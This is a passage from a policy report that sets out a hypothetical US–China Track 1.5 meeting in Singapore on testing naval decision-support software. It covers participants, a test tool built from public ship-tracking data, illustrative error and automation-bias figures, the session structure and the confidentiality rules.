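The following hypothetical design applies these lessons to a Track 1.5 meeting between the United States and China on how to test software that advises a naval headquarters. Two foundations fund the meeting, which takes place in Singapore.

Each country sends nine people: two officials, two retired officers who have run operations rooms, a lawyer, two test specialists from universities or government laboratories, and two company engineers. One official works in the office that approves tests and the other in the foreign ministry or State Department. Four experts from countries that buy from both sides and two facilitators bring the total to 24.

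Government laboratories could supply some of the expertise that companies are reluctant to provide. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends including more industry and technical experts in such dialogues and giving laboratories like Sandia a leading role. Sandia stands to benefit from that advice. As an American nuclear weapons laboratory, it might also alarm the Chinese delegation, so a civilian laboratory may be easier to include.

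Months earlier, the conveners pay a Singaporean university to build a simple tool from public ship-tracking data, so that nobody has to describe a real military system. The tool reads reports about a ship and recommends leaving the ship alone, calling it by radio or alerting the commander. Each national team writes a plan for testing the tool, and the university carries out both plans.

Suppose one team tests the software on 400 ships, and it gives a bad recommendation for eight of them, or 2 percent. The other team tests the people by showing volunteer officers 60 deliberately bad recommendations, with 15 seconds for each. The officers accept 21, or 35 percent.

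The two results are more informative together, since a commander would think the tool was excellent after reading only the first and might refuse to use it after reading only the second. A headquarters that receives 500 recommendations a day would get about ten bad ones, and its officers would accept three or four of these. If the officers had a minute for each recommendation and accepted only five of the 60, they would accept fewer than one bad recommendation a day.

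The calculation assumes that officers catch the tool's own mistakes as often as the planted ones. They may catch fewer of the tool's own, because those could look more plausible. The engineers can debate this at length without discussing any real ship.

| Session | In the room | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | Everyone | Declare ties and agree on rules; one company briefing from each country |
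| Day 1, afternoon | No officials, no briefers | One working group on the software's errors, one on the officers' |
| Day 2, morning | Officials return | Groups present their results; officials say which questions their ministries could answer |
| Day 2, afternoon | No company staff | Write the readout and the questions for governments |

Each country's two company engineers have different roles. One gives her firm's briefing and leaves at lunch on the first day. The other attends as an individual and leaves on the second afternoon, when the group begins to write recommendations that may affect his employer.

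Participants may freely discuss published research and the university's tool. They may describe their own side's approval procedures in general terms, but may not describe the error rates, thresholds or data of any system in service. Engineers may not discuss customers, prices or sales plans. Anyone can answer a question with "I'll reply in writing", and their employer then has 30 days to reply or decline.

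Both governments receive the full list of participants. The public list contains only the people who agree to be named, plus the number of unnamed company staff. Before the meeting, each company also approves a short statement to use if the full list leaks. It explains that the company's engineer described how such software fails and did not sell or negotiate anything.

Two weeks later the conveners publish the tool, both test plans and all the results, so that anyone can repeat the work. A two-page readout names the funders and reports where the teams agreed and differed, without attributing any remark. It ends with a few questions for both governments. One might be whether their navies test how often officers accept bad advice and, if so, how much time the officers have in the test.

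If either government refuses to send officials, the other side's officials do not attend either, and the meeting goes ahead as Track 2 with people who have recently left those posts. If officials attend, they may answer every question with "I can't say". The readout should record that, and the next meeting, six months later, should open with the same questions.
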